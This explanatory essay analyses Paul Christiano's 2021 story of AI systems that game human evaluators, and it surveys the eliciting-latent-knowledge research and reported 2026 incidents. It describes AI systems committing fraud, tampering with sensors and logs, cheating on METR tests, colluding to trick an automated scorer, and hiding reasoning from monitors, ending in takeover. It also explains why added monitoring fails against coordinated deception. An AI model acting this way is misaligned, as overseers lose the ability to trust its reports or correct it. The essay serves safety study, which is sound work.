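# Competitive deployment of poorly understood AI in Paul Christiano's 2021 outer alignment failure story

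## The story and its assumptions

*Another (outer) alignment failure story* is a short speculative story about artificial intelligence. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, posted it in April 2021 on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, two linked websites where people who study AI risk publish and discuss their work. In the story, a fairly competent society lets machine learning systems run its factories, investments, army and eventually law enforcement, although people can judge the systems only by their results. Eventually the systems seize control of the sensors and records people use to judge them, and humans end up dead or powerless. Many people see the danger coming, but deployment continues, partly because any country that stopped alone would fall behind the others.

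Christiano worked at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, where he helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this method, people rate a model's outputs, and training pushes the model towards outputs that earn high ratings. The machines in the story learn in a closely related way. Christiano now leads the Alignment Research Center. According to *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), he was head of safety at the US government's main AI agency from 2024 to 2026 and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation.

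Christiano drafted the story some months before he posted it. On 31 March 2021, fellow researcher Andrew Critch published *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, which includes a similar story of automated companies called the Production Web. This reminded Christiano to post his own. He presented it as the latest in a long series of gradually improving failure stories, which also includes his "What failure looks like" from March 2019, and he credited a wider community with shaping it.

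### What "outer" alignment means

Christiano almost always uses "alignment" to mean intent alignment. In *Clarifying “AI Alignment”*, published in April 2018, he defined an AI system A as aligned with an operator H when "A is trying to do what H wants it to do". If A buys apples because it believes they are H's favourite fruit, when H would rather have had oranges, Christiano still counts A as aligned because it was trying to do what H wanted. Since the definition is about motive, an aligned system can misunderstand an instruction, overlook a harmful side effect, or even build a second system that is not aligned. Better knowledge would make it a better assistant without making it more aligned. Christiano concedes that the definition is extremely imprecise, partly because it is unclear what "trying" means for a machine.

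Researchers roughly divide failures of intent alignment into outer and inner ones. In an outer alignment failure, the system pursues what its training rewarded, but that is not what people wanted. Christiano (2023) gives an example in *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*. If people evaluate code partly by running simple tests on it, a system can earn a high score by writing code that makes the tests malfunction. In an inner alignment failure, the system ends up pursuing something other than what its training rewarded. Christiano's 2018 post uses the familiar analogy of evolution. Natural selection optimised humans for reproductive fitness, but people do not live their lives trying to maximise it.

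Christiano put "(outer)" in the title to flag his assumption that the systems generalize "correctly", which makes this a story about outer failure. In situations unlike any in their training, they keep trying to make things look good to human evaluators, including evaluators aided by instruments and other AI systems, and none develops an unrelated goal. Christiano told a reader that he considers this assumption one of the least realistic parts of the story, and that he has no precise definition of "outer" or "inner".

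### The unaligned benchmark

Christiano also assumes a particular AI design, which he calls the "unaligned benchmark". Roughly, developers train a model to produce outcomes that evaluators rate highly, then let it plan. He had described the design in 2018 as powerful and probably unsafe, and he called it a benchmark because any safer design would have to compete with it.

The system has three parts, which learn in parallel. A predictive model forecasts what the system will observe if it takes a given sequence of actions. A reward model learns to predict the scores that human evaluators give to sequences of actions and their predicted observations. A planner searches through many sequences of actions, using the predictive model to forecast the results of each one and the reward model to score it. The planner's training roughly follows that of AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for board games.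 Whenever the search finds a good move, training adjusts the planner to propose that move sooner next time.

The evaluators' scores take the place of a written definition of a good outcome. This works while the evaluators can follow what the system is doing. Once the reasons for individual actions become too complicated to follow, they can score only whether the consequences look good, and they see those consequences through whatever cameras and reports the system's observations include.

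Christiano stresses that AI could easily work in a totally different way, but he expects the basic story to hold for many different designs. For instance, he doubts that it matters much how far the systems rely on planning. He also assumes that machine learning works well enough over long periods that anyone who wants to remain competitive has to use it. That ability also makes it risky, because a system that can plan far ahead can learn to take harmful steps on the way to a good score.

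### The plot

1. Machine learning starts to run factories, warehouses, shipping and construction. It helps to write code, designs robots, invests money on the basis of complicated forecasts, and designs new machine learning systems. Power plants, roads and chip factories go up at great speed. Investors are desperate not to miss out and cannot tell whether they are in a bubble. Defence contractors use machine learning to design drones, and expect automated systems to manage them in battles too fast for people to follow. American defence officials have no idea what a war would now look like. Their top policy priority is for the boom to go as quickly in the United States as in China, because being even a few years behind might mean national irrelevance. At this point everything still more or less makes sense to people.

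2. Then it stops making sense. People no longer know what the robots in a factory are doing or why one robot design is better than another. Arguments about investments come down to strange claims about where the economy will be in six months. So people judge by results. Amazon pays its shareholders, American cities come through elaborate war games safely, consumers like the products, and the numbers in investment accounts go up.

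3. Some of the results turn out to be fake. An AI financial adviser puts its client into a Ponzi scheme, and although regulators eventually shut the fund, people with bad advisers lose a lot. A factory colludes with its auditors and reports a great quarter with no revenue behind it. In a war game, the defending drones let the enemy take a city as long as corrupted communications make it look as if all is well there. These problems are not hard to fix. Owners impose a large penalty when a fraud comes to light later, they train on the corrected audit figures, and they check satellites as well as messages from the city. The systems learn that the real goal includes nothing looking suspicious next year.

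4. To be safer still, people audit the auditors, and they add so many cameras and other sensors that anyone who tampers with one shows up on a hundred others. Meanwhile the automated factories mostly make components for other automated factories. Chief executives can talk as if they understood their companies only because machine learning assistants supply the talking points, and the army is incomprehensible even to the people in charge of it. Many find this frightening, and Christiano compares it to riding a train that is already too fast to jump off. People could still shut everything down. But a country that did so without China doing the same would be resigning itself to military irrelevance, and it has good forecasts to prove it. People are also getting beautiful new homes and great products, and the harm is hard to point to.

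5. Drones become able to do damage that nobody can trace to a legal person. Every city now needs automated defences against drones that would otherwise steal, kidnap and extort. Before things get that bad, new regulations make attacks easier to attribute, with the help of many more cameras and complicated book-keeping. People do not understand how the rules work, but they can tell that they are fairly safe. In effect, harm to people now lowers the reward of every AI system in the world. The regime grows more incomprehensible with each upgrade and costs the United States little competitiveness, because people strongly prefer rules that do not. Treaties between states seem to work too, in the sense that no one is dying.

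6. For a time people have watchdogs, AI systems trained to find dangers and explain them, and the warnings lead to real changes. Gradually people lose the ability to tell true alarms from bogus ones. Some automated auditors report that there is no problem. Others, trained to be more sceptical, always report a problem that they cannot demonstrate in a way people would understand. Investigators who take a factory apart find huge numbers of incomprehensible robots and components. They can follow a piece of machinery along the supply chain without learning what it is for.

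7. Finally the machinery for detecting problems breaks down completely, and no report shows it. The systems insert security holes into sensors, disrupt communications and physically destroy other sensors too quickly for anyone to notice. They seize data centres and replace the training data with images of good news forever. They stop or kill the people who try to intervene. By the machines' measure everything is now perfect, while the humans are, in Christiano's words, "either dead or totally disempowered". Experts who think about it are not very surprised.

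Christiano calls the text "pretty informal" and states no thesis about competition, so any argument on the subject has to be pieced together from a handful of passages. Those in the story concern investors' fear of missing out, keeping pace with China, the military disadvantage of stopping alone, and the preference for rules that don't reduce competitiveness. In the notes after the story, Christiano adds that machine learning is obligatory for anyone who wants to stay competitive and that rivalry between the United States and China might lead to very fast adoption.

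### Christiano's own caveats

The story was not Christiano's main forecast. Compared with what he expected in 2021, the alignment problem is somewhat harder, society handles AI more competently, and the outcome is worse. He put the story at "maybe" the 10th to 20th percentile on each of those axes, and added that inner alignment turns out to be a surprisingly small problem in it. He gave no probability for the whole story, and multiplying the percentiles would not produce one, because a harder alignment problem makes a worse outcome more likely. One reader was surprised that the ending could be worse than Christiano expected when society does so well. Christiano answered that he expects people to have much more time, as they experience it, to work on these problems, and to make much more progress than they do in the story.

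Christiano's story centres on a world that takes about three years to go from "kind of weird" to the singularity, the point at which machines drive change far beyond human ability to keep up. Researchers call this period takeoff. His own guess was 3 to 30 years, depending largely on what counts as "kind of weird", and three years felt a bit fast to him. He thought a much faster takeoff would make the story much scarier, and a much slower one would make it significantly less scary, mostly because people would have time to solve the problems.

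Christiano was also a bit sceptical that society would be as competent and unified as it is in the story. He saw a likely family of stories in which things go wrong much earlier, with widespread fraud and theft by AI systems until society's ability to correct them collapses along with civilisation. He also left out the huge amount of alignment research that would be under way, much of it with the help of powerful AI. He thought there was a reasonable chance that alignment "just isn't very tractable", in which case the research might not change the ending.

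If the systems did not generalize "correctly", Christiano expected a broadly similar story in which failure usually comes somewhat sooner. A system might care only about the data that goes into one copy of itself, and so need to seize only its own hardware instead of every sensor at once. Or it might have some other arbitrary goal and behave well in training to gain power later. Such a system would only have to stop people from taking back the resources it controlled, which would not require corrupting any sensors. Christiano thought these variants leave more technical ways to avoid failure but are much harder to fix by building more or tougher sensors. He expected some researchers, for example at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, to find his version very implausible for that reason. He told it anyway because he cares specifically about outer alignment and because it has fewer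 moving parts.

Christiano has since revised some of this. In the 2023 talk, he set what he saw as the single most likely route to catastrophe in a very similar world, where AI already runs factories, investment firms and most monitoring before anything bad happens. But he included hidden goals alongside the pursuit of high scores. He has also become more worried. In December 2021 he told the podcast AXRP (2021) that failure to align AI made the future perhaps 10% or 20% worse in expectation, a figure that already allowed for the chance that alignment succeeds. Five years later he told an audience in Toronto that there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, according to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026). The two statements concern different things, so they do not show how much his estimate changed.

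The change in Christiano's view is easier to see on pace. In 2021 he thought three years was a bit fast. In September 2026 he thought full automation of AI research could bring more algorithmic progress in six months than the field had made in nearly a decade, as Raj reports in *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks*.

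## What it means that people cannot audit the systems

The society in *Another (outer) alignment failure story* audits its machines constantly and monitors the auditors' offices and email for threats. The claim that people cannot audit the systems must therefore mean something narrower than an absence of audits, and it helps to separate three abilities.

A person may understand how a factory or a robot works and why an engineer would choose that design over another. They may also be able to follow the reasons for a decision, such as an investment or a battle plan, and judge whether those reasons are sound. And they may be able to check the outcome, such as whether the goods exist or the city is safe, through a channel that the audited system does not control.

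People can see what a system produces without understanding how it works. In his 2023 talk, Christiano said that if someone showed him an Amazon warehouse, he would have little idea what was going on, except that it somehow delivers things. He does not think this is bad in itself, since most people already don't understand most of what happens around them. In his scenario, however, hardly any human understands the most important domains. People then train AI systems on the outcomes of the systems' decisions, much as someone selecting an organism looks at how well it does and ignores how it decides.

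### How the abilities disappear

People first lose their understanding of designs, when they can no longer judge how a factory trades quality against robustness and cost. At almost the same time, they lose the ability to check the systems' reasoning. Investors can read a prediction about electricity prices but cannot assess it, and nobody can reason through a war in which each side is shooting down billions of drones and disrupting the other's communications.

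People can still check outcomes independently long after they stop understanding how the machines work. Engineers who cannot follow the calculations behind a new machine can still test it. But machines gradually take over the instruments these checks depend on, building the communications network and building and placing the sensors. Eventually, people can find out whether a factory makes widgets or weapons only by asking another AI system, and by then training has shaped that system's judgments to ensure that nothing ever causes trouble. There are more audits than ever, but all of them rely on other AI systems.

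### The early failures and their repairs

The financial adviser that chose the Ponzi scheme had learned from the balance in the client's account, which such a scheme raises until the client asks for the money back. Penalizing frauds that are discovered later in effect extends the period over which the adviser is judged. Christiano adds that the systems have seen enough fraud to understand the idea and to plan actions that people won't eventually recognize as fraud. An honest adviser would plan such actions, but so would a swindler skilled enough to avoid detection.

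The factory that colluded with its auditors now learns from corrected figures, which works as long as the later audit is honest. In the war game, the enemy had corrupted the city's communications, so more time would not have helped much. The fix there is to add other channels, such as satellites.

Critch asked Christiano which machines in the story were misaligned and why. Christiano replied that the adviser and the factory understood that their customers would be unhappy when they found out several months later, and went ahead anyway. He called such failures "alignment warning shots". They do little damage on their own and give people a reason to deploy systems that avoid human disapproval over longer and longer periods.

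A penalty deters fraud only if audits catch it often enough. Suppose an honest investment returns 8 and a fraudulent one returns 20, and the owner subtracts 50 if the fraud is discovered, which happens with probability p. Fraud then returns 20 − 50p on average, which beats 8 whenever p is below 0.24. If audits expose half of all frauds, fraud averages −5 and training steers the adviser towards honesty, but if they expose only one in ten, fraud averages 15 and training rewards it.

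The owner could make the penalty ten times larger, but this would protect people only while systems are bad at concealing fraud. Fraud would then be worthwhile only when the probability of detection, p, is below 0.024, which is a real improvement. But concealment would also become more valuable to a system that does cheat, because cutting p by ten percentage points would reduce its expected penalty by 50 instead of 5. Undiscovered fraud would still enter the training data as a success worth 20.

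### Why more sensors are not enough

Watching more closely raises p by less if a tamperer can compromise all the monitoring at once. A hundred cameras that each have a 5% chance of catching a tamperer would together catch one more than 99% of the time, if they fail independently. But if all hundred send their pictures over one network, a tamperer who corrupts the network has to escape notice only once. In the story, machines build the network, and Christiano told Critch that the machines deliberately leave weaknesses in it for intruders who will avoid any appearance of trouble.

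In the story, people ask AI systems to design better sensors, but training a system to do this requires scoring its designs against something people can already measure. If a new sensor detects a deception that every existing instrument misses, its alarm looks false and the design gets a lower score. A flaw that no existing instrument reveals does not lower the score. Training can therefore make sensors cheaper and more numerous without making them better at catching deceptions that people cannot already detect. According to Christiano, sensors improve in this respect only when people recognize good new ideas for extending their reach, or anticipate a problem by thinking about it. This process was always slow and has become hopelessly slow by the end of the story.

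People can partly test the sensors by secretly staging a theft, since whoever stages it knows what really happened and can check the sensor readings against it. This covers every deception they can think of. Christiano spent much of the rest of 2021 working on deceptions that people would not anticipate.

### Eliciting latent knowledge

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), which the Alignment Research Center published in December 2021, eight months after the story, describes the same difficulty in technical terms. Its main example is the SmartVault, a hypothetical building full of sensors and mechanical defences that guards a diamond. The AI system that runs it works much like the unaligned benchmark, with a predictor that forecasts what a camera will show after each possible sequence of actions. Many sequences are far too complicated for people to follow. One of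 them might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera, and the predicted footage would still look perfect.

Yet the predictor could hardly forecast what a tampered camera will show without representing the tampering somewhere inside. "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" takes its name from this internal knowledge. It proposes training an extra component, called a reporter, that uses the predictor's internal workings to truthfully answer plain questions, such as whether the diamond is still in the room. People could then check outcomes again without understanding the designs or plans, and reject a plan if the answer was no.

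Christiano and colleagues considered simpler answers. One was to have many cameras watching one another. They thought this was sensible, but a sophisticated enough plan might defeat all the cameras, and needing more and more sensors to protect a diamond from the AI guarding it seemed dangerous. Another was to refuse to build systems that choose incomprehensible plans by their predicted consequences. They worried that such systems might turn out to be very effective, which could create strong incentives to build them, and that someone might deploy them despite the risk, under the same competitive pressure the story assumes.

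When training a reporter, people can supply answers only for situations they understand, and two very different reporters fit those answers equally well. A "direct translator" translates the predictor's inferences into human terms. A "human simulator" predicts what a person would believe after seeing the video and the list of actions. Wherever people judge correctly, both give the same answers and get the same score. If people sometimes make mistakes, the human simulator scores higher because it reproduces them. When a plan would fool a person, the two disagree, and the human simulator reports that the diamond is safe.

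"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" looks for a solution through a game in which a builder proposes a training strategy and a breaker describes a case where it could fail.

| Training strategy | How a bad reporter could still pass |
|---|---|
| Train on questions that people can answer with confidence | A reporter that imitates human judgment gives the same answers |
| Have a person run the vault, try to fool other people, and label what really happened | A reporter that reasons very well with human concepts spots every human trick, but misses tricks that use physics no human knows |
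| Have AI assistants improve people's understanding of the world first | Teaching people everything the vault's AI has learned may take much more computing than training that AI |
| Search for the picture of the world that would let people predict best | The best picture may contain nothing that corresponds to "diamond" or "robber", so people cannot use it to answer the question |

In this game, the authors want a method that needs only slightly more computing than the unaligned benchmark. If it needed much more, anyone in a hurry could save computing by using the unaligned system instead.

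The game also sets a very high standard, since a single plausible counterexample defeats a strategy even if it would rarely come up in practice. The authors found it plausible at first sight that a reporter trained on easy questions would also answer hard ones honestly. So people may well keep the ability to check outcomes, although in 2021 the authors knew of no training method that would guarantee it.

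The Alignment Research Center hoped for significant progress on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) by the end of 2022. It held a contest for new ideas, and its *Prizes for ELK proposals* describes the problem as unsolved in the worst case. According to Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, the contest drew 197 proposals and paid out $274,000, but more than three years of research have brought only limited progress. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, which introduces a later project by the research group EleutherAI, makes a similar point. People cannot be sure of recovering knowledge that a system has and they lack.

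Researchers have had some practical success in recovering latent knowledge without asking the model for it. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* describes how Anthropic's model Claude Mythos came across the answer key to a test it was taking. Anthropic happened to be running a tool that turns a model's internal activity into words, and the output showed the model planning to hide what it had done. But this is only one case, and nobody yet knows whether such a tool would translate faithfully when people cannot check its output. Christiano and colleagues had the same worry about their reporter.

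### Whether systems would generalize "correctly"

Outcome checks last as long as they do in the story because the systems generalize "correctly", a premise Christiano counts among the story's least realistic parts. If systems keep trying to look good to human evaluators, they try to satisfy every instrument that people consult, so new cameras do improve behaviour for a while. A system with an unrelated hidden goal would only need to pass the audits until it could ignore the auditors. Christiano told Critch there was a pretty good chance that systems would end up pursuing something quite different from what their training rewarded, in which case they would disempower people much earlier.

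The premise also makes it easier for the machines to end up on the same side. Christiano does not think they are all on one team. His example is marketing systems for McDonald's and Burger King, which constantly compete for customers. But a world in which every record shows good news would meet the goals of nearly all the systems at once. Systems with unrelated goals would conflict more, which might give people chances that the story leaves out.

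In the 2023 talk, Christiano thought it very unclear whether penalizing bad behavior would prevent it. He imagined a system that wrecks a server and gets a low score for it. Training might then produce a system that leaves servers alone, or one that makes sure no human can record the low score, since both would avoid the penalty. He also worried that people would train away only the failures they could correct. A system might learn from this that small misdeeds are mistakes and that only a very large one can succeed.

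Christiano described these outcomes as fairly plausible, "tens of percent rather than, like, very likely". He also thought researchers would probably get clear experimental evidence of the problems in advance if they were real.

### Whether another AI would expose the plot

One reader of the story asked why the plot stays secret. Seizing the world's cameras without a mistake would take a lot of preparation, the reader argued, so some security or inspection system should be able to earn an enormous reward by exposing the plot.

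Christiano agreed that it would be enough for someone to expose the AI systems' plot in a way people could understand. People wouldn't even need to set AI systems against one another, because they would already be training some to explain risks. The plot must therefore consist of steps that do not look clearly bad even after someone has pointed out every catch. It might involve tiny machines that behave in complicated ways, interactions between computer systems that people cannot work out, or new AI systems that other AI systems have designed. Simulating the whole plot by brute force could take far too much computation. An honest inspector's warning would then not stand out, because people could no longer tell true alarms from false ones.

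This reply assumes a lot, because an AI inspector could earn trust without explaining the whole plot. It could make small predictions that people can check, such as where to find a flaw in a particular sensor. Christiano acknowledged that there was a lot to say about the tools people would have, and he called this one of the big ways the story is more pessimistic than his default expectation. He expected events to become incomprehensible eventually, but thought it more likely that AI systems would first have enough time to solve alignment or to help people move to a safer world order.

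The 2023 talk suggests another reason why an inspector might keep quiet. Christiano said that if one system behaves badly, other systems will oppose it or flag the problem for humans. He was more worried about many systems failing at once, which he compared to a revolt or a coup. Joining makes sense only if the others join too. While people are firmly in control, rebellion is a losing strategy, and an inspector can expect a reward for reporting it. Once a takeover looks likely to succeed, the people who would have rewarded the inspector may soon be unable to. Christiano thought that a war, or a few early defections that encouraged others, could make rebellion the better strategy.

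### Evidence from recent tests and incidents

Some of the evidence that Christiano expected has since appeared. In June 2026, METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, had trouble interpreting a test result for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (METR 2026). It was estimating the model's "time horizon", the length of software task, measured in hours of a skilled person's work, that the model completes half the time. The estimate depended on how METR scored attempts in which the model cheated by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbade. METR detected more cheating from GPT-5.6 Sol than from any other public model it had tested in the same setup.

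| How METR scored cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR considers none of these figures robust, partly because the suite has few long tasks. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*, only five of the 228 tasks are designed to take 16 hours or more. The estimate also changes more than twentyfold depending on one decision about what counts as success. METR used the long-term trend and other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied, to conclude that the model was probably not far ahead of its rivals. Unlike the people in the story, METR caught enough of the cheating to distrust its own figures.

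METR found the visible misbehaviour somewhat reassuring, because it suggested that OpenAI would notice worse tendencies too. If future models showed much less misbehaviour, METR could become more worried, since the models might have learned to evade detection. METR said an ordinary pre-release evaluation cannot determine whether this has happened, because outsiders would need deep access to a company's internal systems. METR had worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its post. METR did not change its conclusions as a result, but it warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

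The following month, agents that OpenAI was running through a computer security test broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent a total of six days at OpenAI investigating the attack. One of them, Ajeya Cotra, had co-written the report on latent knowledge. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from each other. About 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed to be motivated mainly by learning how the automated scorer worked so that they could trick it, and much less by stealing answer keys.

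Many of these agents had mistakenly been given impossible tasks, and they wrongly believed that the scorer would check how they had reached their answers. Expecting a stricter audit did not make them honest. At least 20% of the agents in the investigators' dataset expressed clear interest in tampering with the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the transcripts contained small falsifications. In a summary of the findings, Greenblatt (2026) notes that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. That looks more like an outer alignment failure, in which systems pursue the score, than like a hidden plan against people. The fit is imperfect, though, because some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others, which a system pursuing only its own score would have no reason to do.

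The incident also bears on the question of the inspector. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents realized the attack was out of scope and unethical, yet over 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board at the time quickly joined in. There were exceptions, including an agent that judged the activity malicious and refused to take part, according to a passage quoted in the LessWrong discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*. An inspector would also have to warn people in terms they could check.

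One of the investigators, writing for the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the incident "a major warning shot" that might be the last. The investigators could still reconstruct much of what had happened because they had over a thousand transcripts, but they sorted the messages with an automated classifier that was especially unreliable at telling attempts to trick the scorer from attempts to tamper with logs. The investigation did not cover OpenAI's safeguards or its planned remedies. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes METR's later call for broader inquiries. Investigators would establish the facts, follow how an agent's reasoning developed, and try to trace the misbehaviour to particular training runs. METR expects a full inquiry could take weeks or months.

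People are also finding it harder to check the reasons behind a model's decisions. Current models often write out their reasoning before they act, in a "chain of thought" that developers use monitors to read. In mid-2025 a group that included several OpenAI researchers called this a valuable but "fragile" way to watch over AI agents, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks*. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it acknowledged a "substantial decrease" in monitorability, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. Astra has more control over its chain of thought than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information there. The trade news site Forkast reports that the measure of control rose from 16.1% to 60.9%.

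OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also rates Astra as better aligned than its predecessor. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, monitors flagged Astra for serious misbehaviour about half as often as GPT-5.6 Sol. Either better behaviour or less revealing reasoning would produce fewer flags, and people cannot tell which it is from the count alone. OpenAI has other alignment tests that point towards better behaviour. It found no sign of hidden messages in the chain of thought, and its evidence that Astra can evade monitors comes largely from tests in which it instructed the model to do so.

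OpenAI's Astra model reportedly used looped Transformers, which pass their work through the same layers repeatedly and so can do more of it without writing anything down. Several safety experts who spoke out in Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture* (2026) were less worried about Astra itself than about other companies, which they expected to adopt the technique and take it further until nobody could follow a model's reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the forecasting group AI Futures Project, warned OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that others might go further even if OpenAI did not, and urged him to lead work on an industry-wide standard.

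## Why firms and investors keep deploying

Many people in *Another (outer) alignment failure story* know that they do not understand the systems they are buying, and some of them are frightened. Christiano spreads his explanation of why they keep buying across the plot, the notes after it and his replies to readers.

### Investors and chief executives

Early in the boom, investors have "super strong FOMO" (fear of missing out). They see huge solar farms going up and want a share. AI finance systems already make many of the investments, relying on complicated forecasts and on audits by other AI systems. Later, most people have no idea what they have invested in or why. The story reminded one reader of the run-up to the 2007–2008 financial crisis, when people were making too much money from complex financial products to mind that even specialists did not fully understand them.

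Later in Christiano's story, a human chief executive's main job is to decide how to delegate to machine learning. An executive considering whether to stop delegating would have to ask the same AI assistants that supply her talking points what it would cost. She could still stop on principle, but shareholders who see only good returns would have little reason to back her.

Christiano told Critch that people invest, buy products and try to pass laws as a means to ordinary ends, such as living happily, keeping their status and staying safe. Nobody in the story wants incomprehensible factories for their own sake. Shareholders expect dividends to spend on a house or on security services, and they expect to be able to vote out a bad chief executive. Someone who stays out of the boom gives up some of the means to these ends.

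Christiano assumes from the start that machine learning is "obligatory if you want to remain competitive", so the story's plot is not evidence for that claim.

### The argument in premises

These passages suggest an argument that Christiano never writes out:

1. Opaque systems perform much better than anything people can understand.
2. Nobody has an aligned method that is equally useful.
3. Anyone who abstains loses something they will not give up.
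4. The harm does not become visible in time.

So each actor deploys.

Christiano asserts that machine learning performs very well, but he never compares the automated economy with a slower one that uses only designs engineers can understand. The difference is probably large, because in the story automated factories build other automated factories and new industrial centres appear in empty country.

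Christiano told Critch that people deployed the systems because they were often useful despite being misaligned, and that nobody replaced them because nobody knew of an aligned alternative that was similarly useful. The story does not explain why people don't switch, and its notes say only that a huge amount of alignment research would be under way and might fail. The "alignment tax" is the performance, time or money that a user gives up by choosing an aligned system. If the tax were close to zero, competition would do little to stop a firm from switching, because the firm could keep its customers.

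Christiano says a country that abstained would lose its military relevance. He calls automation "obligatory" for firms without explaining why, and no company in the story refuses to automate and then goes bankrupt. Presumably, rivals with lower costs and better products would take such a company's customers, and automated investors would put their money elsewhere.

Christiano writes that it "really isn't that clear" what the harm is as long as things stay on track. People in the story are scared, and the experts see the catastrophe coming in general terms, but nobody can point to a particular factory and show what is wrong with it.

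People who expect a catastrophe might refuse to contribute to it even if they can't prove that it is coming. To explain why they carry on, the argument needs a fifth premise, that one actor's refusal would barely change the outcome. Suppose a thousand firms use opaque systems, and each adds 0.01 percentage points to the chance of catastrophe, for a total of ten points. A firm that stops gives up its whole advantage over its rivals but lowers the risk only from 10% to 9.99%, so its managers could believe every warning and still decide to continue.

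With the fifth premise, the argument holds even if the harm is easy to see. The problem is then one of collective action, because everyone might prefer that all of them stop, but nobody gains by stopping alone. Christiano told Critch that people could have avoided the ending in several ways, such as finding an aligned method, or foreseeing the outcome and making deals to prevent it. An aligned method would remove the second premise. A deal would remove the third, because a firm does not fall behind if its rivals stop too.

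### Competition favours systems that look reliable

Reckless firms do badly in Christiano's story. Everyone in it remembers that a sloppily trained system "will immediately sell you out" for a good training reward. By the middle of the story nobody deploys one any more because, as Christiano puts it, "why would you?" A customer whose adviser put her into a Ponzi scheme will look for a better adviser, and a factory owner who has paid for a quarter of faked results will want stricter auditors.

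Competition removes systems that people catch cheating, but like training, it cannot penalize undetected fraud. If a dishonest adviser earns slightly more than an honest one, it wins the customer. The market therefore favours systems that look reliable by every available measure.

One reader expected some groups to build AI systems that did not try to look good to human judges. Christiano said this does happen in the story, but he thought these "rogue" systems create only a minority of the competitive pressure and have the same effect as any other competitor. The story's failure comes early enough that spending on sensor networks and occasional expensive audits does not make the other systems much slower than the rogue ones. So even if the police shut down every rogue system, ordinary companies would still have to keep up with one another.

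### A mathematical model of a race

In other accounts of AI competition, developers knowingly skimp on safety to get ahead. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives a simple model of this, in which *n* teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, which is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, and its AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

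Precautions slow a team down. A team gains little by skipping them when μ is large, because differences in skill usually decide the race, but skipping them can easily win the race when μ is small.

The model also includes how much each team minds losing. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. A team with *e* = 0 does not care who wins, and a team with *e* = 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

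Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing only its own. Take the case in which no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing to a rival is worth *s* × *e*, so the expected gain is ε*se*/μ. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in that case it has added ε to the risk of disaster, at an expected cost of ε/*n*. The gain equals the cost when

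*s* = μ/(*en*).

If μ is at least *en*, the teams choose complete safety. Otherwise the risk of disaster is 1 − μ/(*en*).

For two bitter rivals, with *e* = 1 and μ = 1, the formula gives a safety level of 0.5. Suppose both start at 0.8. A team that cuts its safety by 0.01 gains 0.008 in expected value from the better chance of winning and loses 0.005 from the extra risk, so it cuts. Its rival does the same. They stop at 0.5, where the gain from another cut has fallen to 0.005 and equals the loss. The risk of disaster is then 50%. With five teams, it is 80%.

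Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With μ = 1, their formulas give the following risks of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity (*e*) | Nobody knows any capabilities | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
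| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Less enmity makes the race safer in every case. More surprisingly, the teams are safest when they know nothing about capabilities. When every team knows all the teams' capabilities, the leading team needs only enough of a lead that the second team wouldn't gain by taking more risk. If the two are close, the leader has to give up nearly all of its precautions.

The model only partly fits Christiano's story. Its teams race once for a single prize, whereas his firms compete for customers year after year. Its teams also know exactly how much danger they are accepting. In the model, the winner's AI causes the disaster, so a team that is likely to win has a strong reason to be careful. Each firm in the story adds only a little to a shared danger, so it has less reason to be careful.

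A deeper difference is what counts as a precaution. In the story, audits, cameras and penalties put firms at little disadvantage, and almost everyone adopts them. Such precautions correspond to a large μ, for which the model predicts complete safety, but the story still ends in catastrophe because none of the available precautions makes a system aligned. Refusing any system that people can't understand would put a firm at an extreme disadvantage. If that is the precaution, μ is close to zero and the model predicts that nobody takes any precautions. The model then supports Christiano's argument, provided that understandable systems really are so much worse.

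### Safety policies that depend on rivals

Companies' recent conduct offers some evidence of what they lose by not deploying AI, but most of it comes from AI developers. Christiano's argument also covers the far larger number of firms that only use AI.

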